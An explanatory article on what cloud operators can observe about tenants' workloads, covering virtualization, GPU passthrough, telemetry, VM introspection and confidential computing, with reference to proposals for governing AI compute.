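# What cloud operators can know about the workloads on their machines

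## How is a cloud data centre divided among its customers?

In cloud computing, a company builds a data centre, fills it with machines and rents them to customers over a network, by the hour or month. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google run some of the largest clouds. The company that runs the machines is the operator (policy papers often write "compute provider"). A customer whose software runs on them is a tenant. A workload is a computing task, meaning particular software running on particular hardware.

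Cloud operators serve many tenants at once, and they build their systems so that they need not see what any tenant computes, which appeals to most customers. AWS states that nobody, including its own staff, can log in to the machines behind its main rental service or read a customer's memory. This limited visibility has become a policy question because companies train and run the most advanced AI models in the same kind of data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that operators act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, keeping records, checking what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. How much of this an operator could do depends on what it can find out, which depends on how it has divided up its machines.

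*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), a short document for the US standards agency, lists among the essential features of a cloud that the operator pools its machines among many tenants and meters what they use. An operator that charges by use has to measure that use, so it necessarily knows something about its customers' workloads.

### One server, several tenants

A server is much like an ordinary computer, with a processor made up of several cores (units that can each run a program independently), memory, storage and a network connection. Many tenants need only part of a server, so the operator installs a hypervisor, a layer of software that makes one physical server behave like several separate ones. Each simulated computer is called a virtual machine, or VM. The physical server with its controlling software is the host, and a VM running on it is a guest. The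 tenant can install an operating system in the guest as if it were a separate physical computer.

A guest runs most of its instructions without involving the hypervisor. According to AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer*, an instruction to add or multiply two numbers goes straight to the physical processor, but when a guest tries something that could disturb its neighbours, such as changing the processor's control settings, the processor hands the instruction to the hypervisor. The hypervisor then works out a permitted result and returns control to the guest. This makes VMs fast, and it also means that a hypervisor in ordinary operation keeps no running record of what a tenant computes.

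Processor cores and memory are the simplest things to share out. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a virtual machine (VM) with 16 virtual processors and 32 GiB of memory. The hypervisor reserves a fixed block of memory and eight physical cores for it, each core able to run two streams of instructions at once, and no other tenant uses that memory or those cores while the VM exists. AWS also sells cheaper "burstable" machines for tenants who need the processor only now and then. Two of these may take turns on the same core. A system of credits determines how much time each one gets, and the hypervisor clears out whatever the last tenant left behind before the next one starts.

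Storage works differently because a tenant's disk need not be in the server that runs its VM. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, keeps storage on separate hardware. An Azure virtual disk begins as an empty table. When the tenant first writes something, the system sets aside space on a real disk and records the location in the table. Network filters on the host initially block all of a new VM's traffic, then let through approved kinds. They stop a VM from sending data under a false address and from receiving data meant for a neighbour. AWS has moved network and storage work onto separate cards, which leaves the main processor with what AWS (2024) calls a "deliberately minimized" hypervisor.

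All of this protects tenants from each other. A tenant who wants more isolation can pay for a dedicated host, a server that runs no other customer's VMs. Protecting tenants from the operator is harder because the operator's software runs beneath their VMs. Whether that software can read the VMs' memory is a separate question.

### Four ways to rent

The VM is the standard product. According to Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation*, Microsoft is responsible for the hypervisor and everything below it, and the tenant is responsible for the guest operating system and everything above it.

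A container packages a program with the files it needs, and is lighter than a VM. Containers on one machine share the core of a single operating system. In a typical container service, the operator runs that operating system and the tenant supplies only the container. A shared operating system isolates tenants less strongly than a hypervisor does, so AWS runs the containers of some services inside very small VMs. According to AWS, these VMs can start a tenant's code in as little as 125 milliseconds and use about 5 MiB of extra memory each.

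Bare metal is a whole physical server with no operator hypervisor beneath the tenant's system. Tenants use it for software that needs processor features requiring direct access to the hardware, or software whose licence or support terms rule out virtual machines. All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020) gives the example of VMware, a maker of virtualisation software, whose own hypervisor runs directly on AWS's bare-metal servers. In such cases the tenant, not the operator, divides up the server. The operator still controls the network, as Heim and colleagues note, and the building and power supply.

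With a finished service, the seller runs everything and the customer can change at most a few settings, so the customer rents no machine in any practical sense. Examples include web-based email and an interface to an AI model, where the customer sends in text and gets text back.

| Way of renting | Hardware and physical network | Hypervisor | Operating system | Program | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
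| Virtual machine | Operator | Operator | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Container service | Operator | Operator, where there is one | Operator | Tenant | Tenant |
| Bare metal | Operator | None, or the tenant's own | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Finished service | Operator | Operator, where there is one | Operator | Operator | Tenant supplies inputs, operator processes them |

The last row can involve two companies. An AI company may rent a cluster from an operator and use it to sell access to its model. The AI company has to process its users' text to answer their questions. The data centre's operator has one tenant with a lot of busy machines, and no business reason to see what the users write. The answer to whether "the cloud" can see what an AI model is used for may therefore be completely different for the two companies.

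### AI chips and clusters

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a procedure for combining them with an input. Training adjusts the weights using data. Fine-tuning is a smaller round of training that adapts an existing model. Inference runs the finished model to get outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. All three consist mainly of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, which are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one calculation on numbers that can have a fractional part. The total amount of work is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

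An ordinary processor can do this arithmetic, but slowly. An AI chip has many simple cores that apply the same operation to whole arrays of numbers at once, which suits the matrix multiplication that AI models rely on. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), named for their original use in drawing images.

A hypervisor can split one GPU among several VMs, and NVIDIA sells software that does this. For AI work, the more common advice is to use GPU passthrough, which gives one VM direct control of a whole physical GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Passthrough*, a guide from the cloud software maker OpenNebula, recommends it for both training and inference. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to the VM and then does not handle the traffic between them. According to the chipmaker AMD, passthrough is nearly as fast as running without a hypervisor, provided the server has a unit that controls which parts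 of memory a device can access.

The arrangement that provides that speed also reduces what the operator can see. The tenant now controls the driver, the program that runs the chip. NVIDIA's *Using GPU Pass-Through* warns that only software inside the VM can monitor the performance of a passed-through GPU, and that tools working through the hypervisor lose access to it. This is a side effect of taking the hypervisor out of the path, not a deliberate privacy measure, and it removes the most obvious place from which an operator might watch an AI workload. The operator can still take measurements from outside the VM, such as the electricity a server draws.

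Large models need far more than one chip. A node is a single server, often with several AI chips in it, and a cluster is a group of nodes with a fast network between them. Direct links between chips limit how finely an operator can divide a node, because NVIDIA's rules for passthrough require all GPUs directly connected by NVLink to go to the same VM. AWS rents out clusters by reservation. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML* offers one to 64 machines at a time, with up to 512 GPUs in all, or eight per machine. AWS places the machines in a reservation close together so that data can pass quickly between them. *Capacity Blocks for ML* lets a customer combine reservations to reach up to 256 machines. That is still small compared with the clusters for the most advanced models, which Heim and colleagues put at thousands to tens of thousands of chips.

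A cloud operator faces quite different problems with a server shared by many small tenants than with a cluster rented whole to one AI company. On the shared server, the hypervisor keeps the tenants apart, and the power reading for the whole machine mixes the activity of everyone on it. The cluster has only one tenant, so if the operator keeps a hypervisor there at all, it serves to manage the machines and to separate the tenant from the operator. A reading of power or network traffic then belongs to one known customer, which makes it much easier to interpret. Customers on this scale are also few, so an operator could look into each of them with some care. However, the tenant may have taken the cluster as bare metal and run all the software itself.

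### Five things an operator might know

Suppose a customer rents 64 AI chips from AWS, as eight machines with eight GPUs each, for 28 days. This is an ordinary order, and 28 days is one of the standard periods in AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. The question "What is the customer doing?" then breaks down into five smaller ones.

1. Who runs the workload? The operator has a name, a means of payment and the network addresses from which somebody logs in. These may lead to a real company or to a shell that somebody set up last week. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this information.

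2. How much computing does it use? Sixty-four chips for 672 hours come to 43,008 chip-hours. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 FLOP per second (a round number, for illustration), the month's ceiling is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The true figure will be lower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. It may also cover one long job or fifty short ones, so the customer's total is only an upper limit for any single workload.

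3. What type of task is it? The customer could be training a model, running one for paying users, or doing something unrelated to AI, such as a physics simulation, since scientific work also uses these chips. The order for 64 chips looks the same in each case.

4. Which code, model and data does it use? Say the customer is fine-tuning a freely available language model on a large collection of malicious software. To know that, someone has to identify the model and the files. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that operators could not verify such details without direct sight of the customer's code or data, though they hoped that new hardware protections would change this.

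5. What is it for? A security firm might train this model to recognise malicious software, and a criminal group might train the same model on the same files to write more of it. Up to the end of the month the two workloads could be identical to the last instruction. The difference lies in what people intend and what they do with the weights afterwards, and no reading from the machine contains it.

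The list runs roughly from easy to hard, but the answers do not depend on one another in that order. An operator can know the exact number of chip-hours used and still have a false name on the account. It can also know the customer well, and have a signed statement of purpose on file, without knowing whether the chips are doing what the statement describes.

### Checking the tenant and checking the operator

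So far, the operator has been the one trying to find out what a customer is running. It owns the meters, can inspect its own hardware, and can switch the customer off. The tenant is the one with a reason to mislead, and might describe a training run as a physics simulation. A declaration is a statement by a tenant or an operator about what the chips are running.

A regulator asking the same questions about the same 64 chips is a verifier, meaning that it has to check a declaration without trusting whoever made it, in this case the operator. The operator could use its billing record to establish chip-hours, but the regulator has to treat that record as another unverified claim. An operator that wanted to protect a good customer could leave the job out of its report or book it under another name. A power meter doesn't help if the operator owns it and can edit the readings. The regulator needs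 evidence that the operator cannot forge, perhaps from the regulator's own instruments or from hardware that signs statements about the software it has loaded.

The two kinds of checking differ most when there is no independent operator. Many AI developers run their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues point out that developer and operator are then essentially the same entity, with every reason to collude. They still count such companies as compute providers, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by calling its use internal. For this case they suggest closer supervision, protected channels for whistleblowers and direct inspection by the regulator, none of which relies on the operator's word.

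## What do operators record about their customers' machines?

Operators keep records about their customers to send bills, catch fraud, keep machines working, meet legal duties such as financial record keeping, and sell more services. Heim and colleagues sorted these records into five categories and considered whether operators already collect each one and whether a customer could falsify it.

| Category | Examples | Do operators collect it? | Main reason | Can a customer falsify it? |
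|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, network addresses | Yes | Billing, fraud checks | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, at least at some operators | Maintenance | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
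| Node-level readings | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | Maintenance, tuning the service | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | None | The operator has no record to falsify |

Operators hold a lot of identity data, and it is the easiest kind to fake. Besides names and card numbers, they may have tax numbers, copies of government identity documents, time zones and the language set on a customer's device. Heim and colleagues point to websites that, by early 2024, claimed to use AI to produce convincing pictures of fake identity documents. Companies that sell AI chips abroad have a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that these sellers mostly check customers by collecting information such as an address, an incorporation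 date and financial statements. A front company can supply all of those. For riskier customers, banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on who really owns a company. Heim and colleagues think cloud operators could do the same for their largest customers.

A billing record is much harder to falsify because the operator creates it. The customer can use only the chips the operator assigns, and the operator counts the hours. However, a customer can spread its work over several operators, in which case each bill accurately records only part of the work.

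Customers can partly control readings of power or traffic. A customer can't edit the operator's meter, but it controls what the machine is doing while the meter runs. It could send pointless traffic or run a deliberately inefficient program, though it would pay for the wasted time.

Some node-level readings are much more intrusive than others. Many operators can see that a chip's cores are busy. AI chips also have counters that can show how many calculations a chip did at each level of numerical precision, which would help to tell AI from most scientific work. Heim and colleagues say it is unusual to collect these counts for an individual customer, and think an operator would have to spell out the practice in its terms of service. They expect any node-level reading to be difficult to get on bare metal.

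The evidence for this account is fairly thin. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial operators between October 2023 and February 2024, and read the privacy policies of six companies, including AWS, Microsoft and the smaller AI cloud CoreWeave. A privacy policy covers what a company may collect, which may be more than it does collect. The paper is also slightly inconsistent. Its main summary describes power and network readings as data operators already have, while its more detailed appendix makes the narrower, safer claim that only "some" operators collect them.

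Later work has done little to fill this gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives almost the same list of available records (chip types, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth) and cites earlier papers for it. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors use allocation logs, bills and usage readings to check how much computing a cloud supplies to each customer, and they take their counting method from Heim and colleagues. The operators' own technical manuals are better evidence about particular readings than any of these papers.

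### What Microsoft had to ask its own staff

An operator can have a record of what a machine is doing and still not know basic things about the workload. Huang, Parayil and colleagues (2024), in *Workload Intelligence*, call cloud workloads "essentially opaque" to the platform that runs them. They write that customers typically give the platform only their choice of VM type and perhaps one extra label, such as permission to shut the VM down when somebody else needs the space.

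A questionnaire went to the owners of all 990 internal workloads at one large cloud provider, and the owners of 188 replied. Those 188 workloads used 1.4 million processor cores and more than 400,000 virtual machines, and included web search, office software and video calls.

*Workload Intelligence* doesn't name the provider, but most of its authors worked at Microsoft, and a companion paper, evidently on the same survey, names the company. In that paper, *Towards Cloud Efficiency with Large-scale Workload Characterization*, Parayil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also report 188 replies, though from 1,034 workloads and with "over 100,000" VMs. They say the survey covered one of Microsoft's 14 divisions, which they chose partly because its workload owners were easier to reach. The totals are therefore approximate, and "all internal workloads" may mean all those of a single division.

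The researchers asked 21 questions on the form, including what each workload was for, whether it served people directly, whether it could tolerate delays, whether it could survive losing some of its VMs, and whether it could move to another geographic region. Weighted by core count, about a quarter of the workloads tolerated delays. About 61% could keep running after losing at least some of their VMs, and a similar share could move at least partly to another region.

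Answers like these let an operator put a delay-tolerant job on spare capacity or move it to wherever electricity is cheap. Huang and colleagues built a system that lets workloads send such requirements to the platform, and estimate that it would cut customers' prices by 48.8% on average. Microsoft therefore had a strong financial reason to want this information. Although it owned the machines and the software running on them, and kept an internal directory of its workloads, its researchers still had to send out a form, and they received no reply for about four in five workloads.

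"Opaque" here, though, mostly means that the operator doesn't know what a workload's owner wants. A graph of processor use can show that a job took three hours, but not whether the owner would have minded if it had taken six. Telling whether a chip is training an AI model is a different problem, because training might leave a physical trace. The survey is also a poor guide to that problem because Parayil and colleagues left AI training out, reasoning that it runs offline on dedicated GPU clusters.

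They also conclude that asking owners doesn't scale, because a cloud has too many workloads. That objection is much weaker for large AI clusters, where an operator might have only a few dozen customers to ask. But outside customers might gain from answering falsely, whereas Microsoft was asking its own employees, who had nothing obvious to gain.

### Guessing from patterns of use

When operators can't ask customers what a VM is for, they guess from how it is used. Software that serves people tends to follow their daily routine, and Parayil and colleagues treat a periodic pattern of use as one sign of a "user-facing" workload. If a VM's processor is busy every morning and quiet every night, people are probably waiting for its responses. A steady or irregular load is more likely to be a job that can be delayed.

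The operator can combine such a guess with simple thresholds. One common use is oversubscription, promising customers more processor capacity than a server has, expecting that they won't all need it at once. In Parayil and colleagues' rules, a workload is suitable if it tolerates delay or doesn't serve people directly, and if its peak processor use stays below 65% for 95% of the time. The operator can measure processor use, but it has to guess or ask whether the workload tolerates delay or serves people directly.

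Operators can make other decisions from measurements alone, without knowing what the software does. For example, they can suggest a smaller VM to a customer who is paying for one that is far too big. The rule here is that average use of both processor and memory should stay below 25%, and peak use below 50%, again for 95% of the time.

Huang and colleagues complain that many of the inferred traits have "questionable accuracy". When operators know nothing else about a VM, they therefore assume that it needs the highest reliability and can't be moved. If they're wrong, they lose some savings. Somebody trying to detect unreported AI training from similar data would have no equally harmless default, since a mistake would mean either missing a training run or accusing an innocent customer.

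### Memory: the same reading at two operators

Operators collect host-side readings without the tenant's cooperation, because these come from the hypervisor or from equipment outside the VM. Guest-side readings come from a program running inside the VM, usually called an agent, which the tenant can normally install or remove.

By default, AWS collects several measurements from the host, including processor use, network traffic and the number of disk operations, but not memory use. According to AWS's *How do I send memory and disk metrics from my EC2 instances*, customers have to install an agent to see how much memory the operating system is using or how full its disks are. This is probably because the hypervisor only sets the memory aside, while the guest's operating system keeps track of which parts its programs are using.

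This affects AWS's own products. AWS sells advice on what size of machine to choose through a tool named Compute Optimizer, and AWS's *EC2 instance metrics* tells customers to install the agent if they want the tool to take memory into account.

Azure, by contrast, provides this reading without an agent. Microsoft lists the memory available inside a VM among its standard platform readings and samples it every minute. For other readings, Microsoft follows the usual practice of providing host data from the start and guest data only through an agent. Whether a cloud operator can see how much memory a customer is using therefore depends on how the company has built its service.

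Even readings with the same name can differ. AWS includes the time its own code spends running a VM in that VM's processor use, and warns that tools inside the guest may show a different percentage. Google Cloud reports processor readings from the hypervisor alongside similar ones from its agent. An auditor comparing a tenant's logs with the operator's should therefore expect some differences, even if neither has been falsified.

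### AI chips under passthrough

GPUs should be harder for operators to observe than memory, because passthrough puts the GPU's driver inside the tenant's VM. The manuals for ordinary GPU machines are consistent with this. Google Cloud tells customers to use its agent to track how busy a GPU is or how much of its memory is in use. The agent gets more detailed counters from NVIDIA's monitoring software, which it contacts at an address inside the VM, according to Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*.

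For its large AI machines, however, Google collects many readings without the guest's help. *GCE GPU monitoring guide* distinguishes "in-band" readings, which agents take inside the guest, from "out-of-band" readings, which Google collects at the infrastructure layer. Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* gives the full list, which includes each GPU's power in watts, its temperature, the total time it has been busy and whether its cores are active. The list also covers the direct links between GPUs and the traffic between groups of machines. On some of the newest clusters, Google also reports the bytes passing through each port of the network switches, labelled with the customer's reservation.

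The guide adds that its references to VMs also cover bare-metal machines with supported GPU types, so an operator can collect data about the chips even without a hypervisor. NVIDIA's warning about passthrough concerns tools that work through the hypervisor, and a server can send data about its hardware in other ways.

Google offers the out-of-band GPU readings only for certain recent machine types that customers have reserved, and not for the cheap "spot" VMs that it can reclaim at short notice. The manuals describe what Google shows to customers, and it may well collect more for itself. They are therefore good evidence that the readings they list are possible, but if a reading isn't listed, that is only weak evidence that Google doesn't have it.

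Google collects all this mainly to find faults. For example, it uses the data to estimate whether a server is likely to deteriorate in the next five hours. In a large training run, the chips constantly wait for one another, so a single slow machine can delay the rest.

Google also uses software inside the guest to find such machines. GPUs working together exchange data through NCCL, an NVIDIA software library. Google Cloud supplies an add-on that records how long each exchange takes and which algorithm it used. The monitoring guide lists these data among the out-of-band readings, but the add-on loads inside the customer's program. Some of Google's ready-made system images turn it on automatically. Customers can turn it off, but they then lose slow-machine detection.

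Google does much the same with TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. *Stop Training Blind*, a post on Google's developer forum, explains that Google's standard TPU images start a monitoring agent when the machine boots, and gives the one-line command that stops it. Customers can also have their software report how much time it spends on productive steps, such as the forward and backward passes of training. Those reports would show whether a customer was training a model, but only if the customer chose to set them up and reported honestly.

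An operator may therefore have very informative data about most of its AI customers simply because they keep the default settings. A customer with something to hide would switch these programs off, and the operator would then have only the host-side readings.

### What the management controller can still read

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own network connection and keeps working when the main operating system has crashed or was never installed. Technicians use it to restart machines remotely and to check sensors such as thermometers and power meters. It doesn't depend on the tenant's software, so it works the same way with passthrough.

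Operators talk to these controllers through a standard interface called Redfish. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes how the company's power-management software uses the interface to collect power readings and performance data from its DGX servers. The software can also limit power for a whole server or separately for its GPUs, processors and memory. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, the interface is on by default for users with administrator rights on the DGX B200, an eight-GPU server. Other manufacturers offer something similar. Lenovo's *GET*, a reference page for programmers, describes a request that returns the current power draw of a single GPU on some Lenovo models.

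An operator that rents out a server as bare metal can still track each chip's power use if it keeps control of the management controller. It can also slow the chips down by lowering their power limit. The power readings show roughly how hard a chip is working, but the operator has to infer the type of work.

The chipmaker may hold records too. NVIDIA runs a monitoring service for owners of its hardware. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* states that the service's agent collects a description of each enrolled machine and then regular readings. The agent runs in-band, so it depends on the cooperation of whoever controls the system.

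### How often, and for how long

AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances* lists a default interval of five minutes between data points, or one minute if the customer turns on detailed monitoring. Google's agent collects NVIDIA's GPU counters every 60 seconds unless the customer changes the setting.

The customer in the earlier example had 64 GPUs in eight machines for 28 days. A five-minute interval gives 8,064 data points per machine for each type of reading. Recording every GPU's power draw once a minute would produce about 2.6 million numbers, or about 20 megabytes at eight bytes each. A laptop could hold such records for thousands of customers this size, so storage space is not a major obstacle to keeping them.

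The long intervals lose information. A chip that alternates every second between full power and almost none can have the same one-minute average as a chip running steadily at about half power. The difference hardly matters for billing or planning, but it could matter a great deal to somebody trying to recognise a particular type of computation from its pattern of power use.

Heim and colleagues found that operators usually have written retention policies, which vary with the sensitivity of the data and its legal or business use, and that they keep records for as long as the law or their own purposes require. Operators need billing records for accounting and tax, but they have little use for a temperature reading once they know the machine is healthy. An investigator who arrives a year after a suspicious training run may therefore find the invoice but few other records.

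Operators also record events. When one of Google's machines stops unexpectedly, the company writes a report that gives the time and cause, distinguishing a hardware failure from a shutdown by the customer. Google usually issues the first version within an hour and the final one within three days. These reports could help an investigator explain a gap in the other readings.

### Idle and forgotten machines

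Customers pay for a rented machine even when it is idle, so billing records alone can't show whether it is busy. Operators can tell from host-side readings of processor use or GPU power. Google says one purpose of its agent is to find underused GPUs, and the rules for suggesting smaller VMs have a similar purpose.

It is harder to tell why a machine is idle. The machine might be a backup for emergencies, or a server left over from a project that ended last year. The readings could be the same in both cases, so the operator would again have to ask the owner, who may have forgotten the machine or left the company.

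Huang and colleagues calculate from the Microsoft survey that only 2.1% of the cores belonged to workloads suited to a smaller VM, which gives a rough idea of how much capacity was oversized among the workloads surveyed. We can learn little about forgotten machines from this figure, because it covers only workloads whose owners answered a questionnaire about them.

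## Can an operator look inside a running virtual machine?

A hypervisor controls which parts of a server's memory each VM uses, so it can usually read an ordinary VM's memory too. Introspection means reading a VM's memory from outside to learn what is running inside. It isn't possible on bare metal, which has no operator hypervisor.

The idea came from computer security. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) proposed running a program that detects hackers outside the VM, with the hypervisor supplying it with the contents of memory. A program inside the computer can monitor a great deal, but a hacker who takes over the machine can disable it or feed it false information. A program that monitors only the network is safer but has access to much less information.

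### From bytes to programs

The hypervisor supplies the virtual machine's memory as a very long row of numbers. Garfinkel and Rosenblum give the example of checking whether a hacker has altered sshd, a program that handles remote logins. The hypervisor can fetch any page of memory (a small block of fixed size), but it has no record of which pages belong to sshd, or of which parts of the program are in memory and which are on disk. The guest's operating system keeps those records in its own format, somewhere in the same memory. Researchers call this problem the semantic gap.

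Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, dealt with it in four steps.

1. The hypervisor presents the VM's whole memory as if it were one large file.
2. A second program holds a description of the guest's kernel (the core of its operating system), including where the kernel keeps its tables. It uses this to find the list of running programs.
3. From each entry in the list, it follows the stored addresses to the program's code, data and network connections.
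4. Short scripts then test the results. One script asks the guest for its own list of running programs and compares the two lists. If a program is in memory but missing from the guest's list, somebody is probably hiding it.

This works only if the guest arranges its memory as expected. Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe hackers who switched a kernel to a new table but left the old one in place, so a checker kept inspecting the unused table. The danger is greater for an operator investigating its own customer, because the customer chooses the guest's operating system and has time to rewrite parts of it.

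A cruder method is to search all of memory for a signature, a sequence of bytes that appears in a known program. This requires few assumptions about how the guest arranges its memory. Livewire's signature search found every attack tool for which it had a signature, sometimes before the tool had started, because a copy passed through memory during the download. It also raised false alarms at first. Searching for "adore", the name of one of the tools, is reasonable in a few system files but far too broad for all of memory.

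The semantic gap is still a practical problem. According to *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025), traditional tools rely on handwritten rules or manual analysis. The paper tries machine learning instead, first on the memory of a single program and then on whole VMs.

### Recognising an AI model

Suppose the operator wants to know which model the customer with 64 AI chips is fine-tuning. The closest thing to a demonstration is *AI Psychiatry*, by Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024). They wanted to help investigators recover the exact model from, for example, a crashed self-driving car.

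One tool starts with copies of the computer's main memory and its AI chip's memory. It finds the running Python program (most AI software uses Python) and searches Python's internal list of objects until it finds one built like a neural network. From that object, it gets the name and shape of each layer and eventually the addresses of the weights.

The software recovered all 30 test models perfectly, taking between 74 seconds and almost six hours for each. The models were five designs, each tested under six framework versions in total across TensorFlow and PyTorch. Supporting an additional version took three to five new descriptions of how the framework arranges its data, so someone would have to keep the tool up to date. The largest model had about 95 million weights. A language model with 70 billion weights is about 740 times larger and would normally be spread over several chips, which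 the tests didn't cover.

Memory on the AI chip was the harder part. It has its own addresses, which the ordinary processor can't use directly, so a copy of main memory doesn't include it. It also contains almost no labels, because the frameworks keep the names, shapes and addresses of the layers in main memory and fill the chip with unbroken runs of numbers. Oygenblik and colleagues say that without those records, it's impossible to tell where one block of weights ends and the next begins.

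They copied the chip's memory with an NVIDIA debugging tool that runs inside the virtual machine and pauses the program while copying. Under passthrough, the tenant controls the chip's driver, so an operator could hardly do the same without the tenant's help.

The operator has other ways to look inside. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that an untrusted hypervisor can leak the data passing between the processor and the AI chip unless the chip is in a confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that somebody with physical access to an AI chip can copy its memory without disturbing the workload, and a cloud operator has physical access to all its chips. Both papers treat these as attacks to defend against, and neither is evidence that any operator does this to its customers.

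An operator with a copy of the weights could recognise a well-known model quite easily. *GPUBreach* (2026) calculated simple statistics for each layer of some freely available language models and compared them with weights taken from a chip's memory. Fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 matched their own family with a similarity of at least 0.99, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. No other family scored above 0.29. An operator could therefore probably tell if a customer were fine-tuning Llama 3, but would have nothing to compare with a new model trained from scratch. A customer could also make recognition harder by scattering the weights around the chip's memory, as *CloakLM* proposes.

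### Google's scanner

Google already sells a form of introspection. Its VM Threat Detection service reads a guest's memory from the hypervisor immediately after the VM is created and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing the VM or installing anything inside it.

The service looks for software that mines cryptocurrency, which intruders often install on other people's machines, and for rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. According to Google Cloud, it detects mining partly by comparing hashes of the programs in memory with those of known mining software. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and changing the data almost always changes the hash. An intruder could evade this check by altering the program slightly, so the service also searches for patterns, such as the fixed numbers that certain mining calculations use.

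Besides hashes, Google's scanner uses a list of application names, the processor time each program takes, the processor's hardware counters and information about the machine code that has run. To find rootkits, it works out which operating system the guest uses and checks whether the kernel in memory matches the expected version. Google has therefore bridged the semantic gap for common Linux systems, at least well enough for these tasks.

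Google Cloud states several limits:

- The service can't scan Google's Confidential VMs, because their memory is encrypted.
- It doesn't support VMs with Arm processors.
- On Windows it has limited coverage of mining software and can't detect rootkits.
- A separate daily search of disks for malicious files skips any disk that the customer has encrypted with its own keys.

Memory on AI chips isn't listed among the things the scanner examines, so the scanner would probably miss a model's weights even on a machine it can scan.

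The service comes with the Premium tier of Google's security product and is on by default, but the customer can turn it off. It sends its findings to the customer's security staff. Google says that automated systems process the contents of memory, and that the service analyses only what it needs to detect threats.

### Amazon's locked hosts

AWS has taken almost the opposite approach. It promises that staff can't log in to hosts or read guests' memory, because the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath all its modern rental machines, has no mechanism for either. Staff maintain the servers through a limited set of logged commands, none of which can return customer data. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that most commercial hypervisors, by contrast, give administrators full access.

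AWS admits that this sometimes prevents its engineers from debugging a subtle fault in place on a customer's server. They then have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware. AWS accepts that this is less convenient but considers it the better trade-off.

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review its security claims about the Nitro System. The resulting report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023, French edition), examined seven claims, including that no employee can log in to a host, that no maintenance command can reach customer content, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. It concluded that the system's design fully supports all seven.

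The review was fairly narrow, however. Redford and Kuan interviewed AWS engineers and read AWS documents, but did no hands-on testing. They did not review the Nitro hypervisor, the firmware, the special cards that handle storage and networking, or the physical security of the buildings. They say they can't confirm that AWS built the system as designed. They also give no assurance about later policy changes, whether AWS makes them voluntarily or because it is compelled to.

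That last caveat matters for regulating cloud computing. The seven statements are mostly about what an individual employee can do, and "no mechanism" describes only the system as it stands. AWS writes and signs the software on its hosts, so it could presumably write a hypervisor that reads guests' memory and install it through the normal process, if it wanted to or if a government ordered it to.

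In 2026 AWS filled part of the gap in the review. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a small component of the hypervisor through which all access to a guest's memory, processor state and devices has to pass. AWS has formally verified this component, meaning that it has proved mathematically that the code behaves as specified in every situation the proof covers, where ordinary testing can only try some of them. Saidi lists four results:

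- No unauthorised party can read or alter a guest's private data.
- Each verified command does what its specification requires.
- The code doesn't fail with errors while running.
- The code doesn't mishandle memory, for example by reading past the end of a block.

This is much stronger evidence than interviews with engineers, but it covers a smaller part of the system. It applies only to machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor, and so far only to the commands for starting, running and shutting down a VM. The proof also assumes that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) work correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, but the proofs apply only to the version of the code that AWS verified.

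### Encrypting memory against the operator

A tenant on the Nitro System still has to trust software that AWS writes. Confidential computing, in its usual sense, aims to remove the need to trust the operator's software by having the processor protect the guest's memory. AWS's *Confidential computing* defines the term more broadly, as using specialised hardware and firmware to protect code and data from outside access during processing, and counts the ordinary Nitro System as an example. Two providers may therefore advertise "confidential computing" while asking their customers to trust quite different things.

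In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the guest's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. Intel, AMD and Arm each have their own version. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains how Arm's works. The hardware keeps a table of who may use each page of memory and checks it on every read or write. If the hypervisor tries to read a page that belongs to a confidential VM, the hardware blocks it. The encryption adds protection against physical tampering with the memory chips. A tenant can use attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, to check what it is running on.

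Ordinary introspection fails on confidential VMs, so Google's scanner has to skip them. But tenants may still want an outside check for hackers in their own VMs. Qu and colleagues therefore moved the introspection software into a small trusted layer that manages confidential VMs and that the hypervisor can't read. This layer scans the guest and encrypts the results for the VM's owner, so the operator can pass them on but can't read them. The layer can also set its own scan times, so that a dishonest operator can't warn an intruder of a coming scan. In tests on Arm's simulator, it detected a real rootkit.

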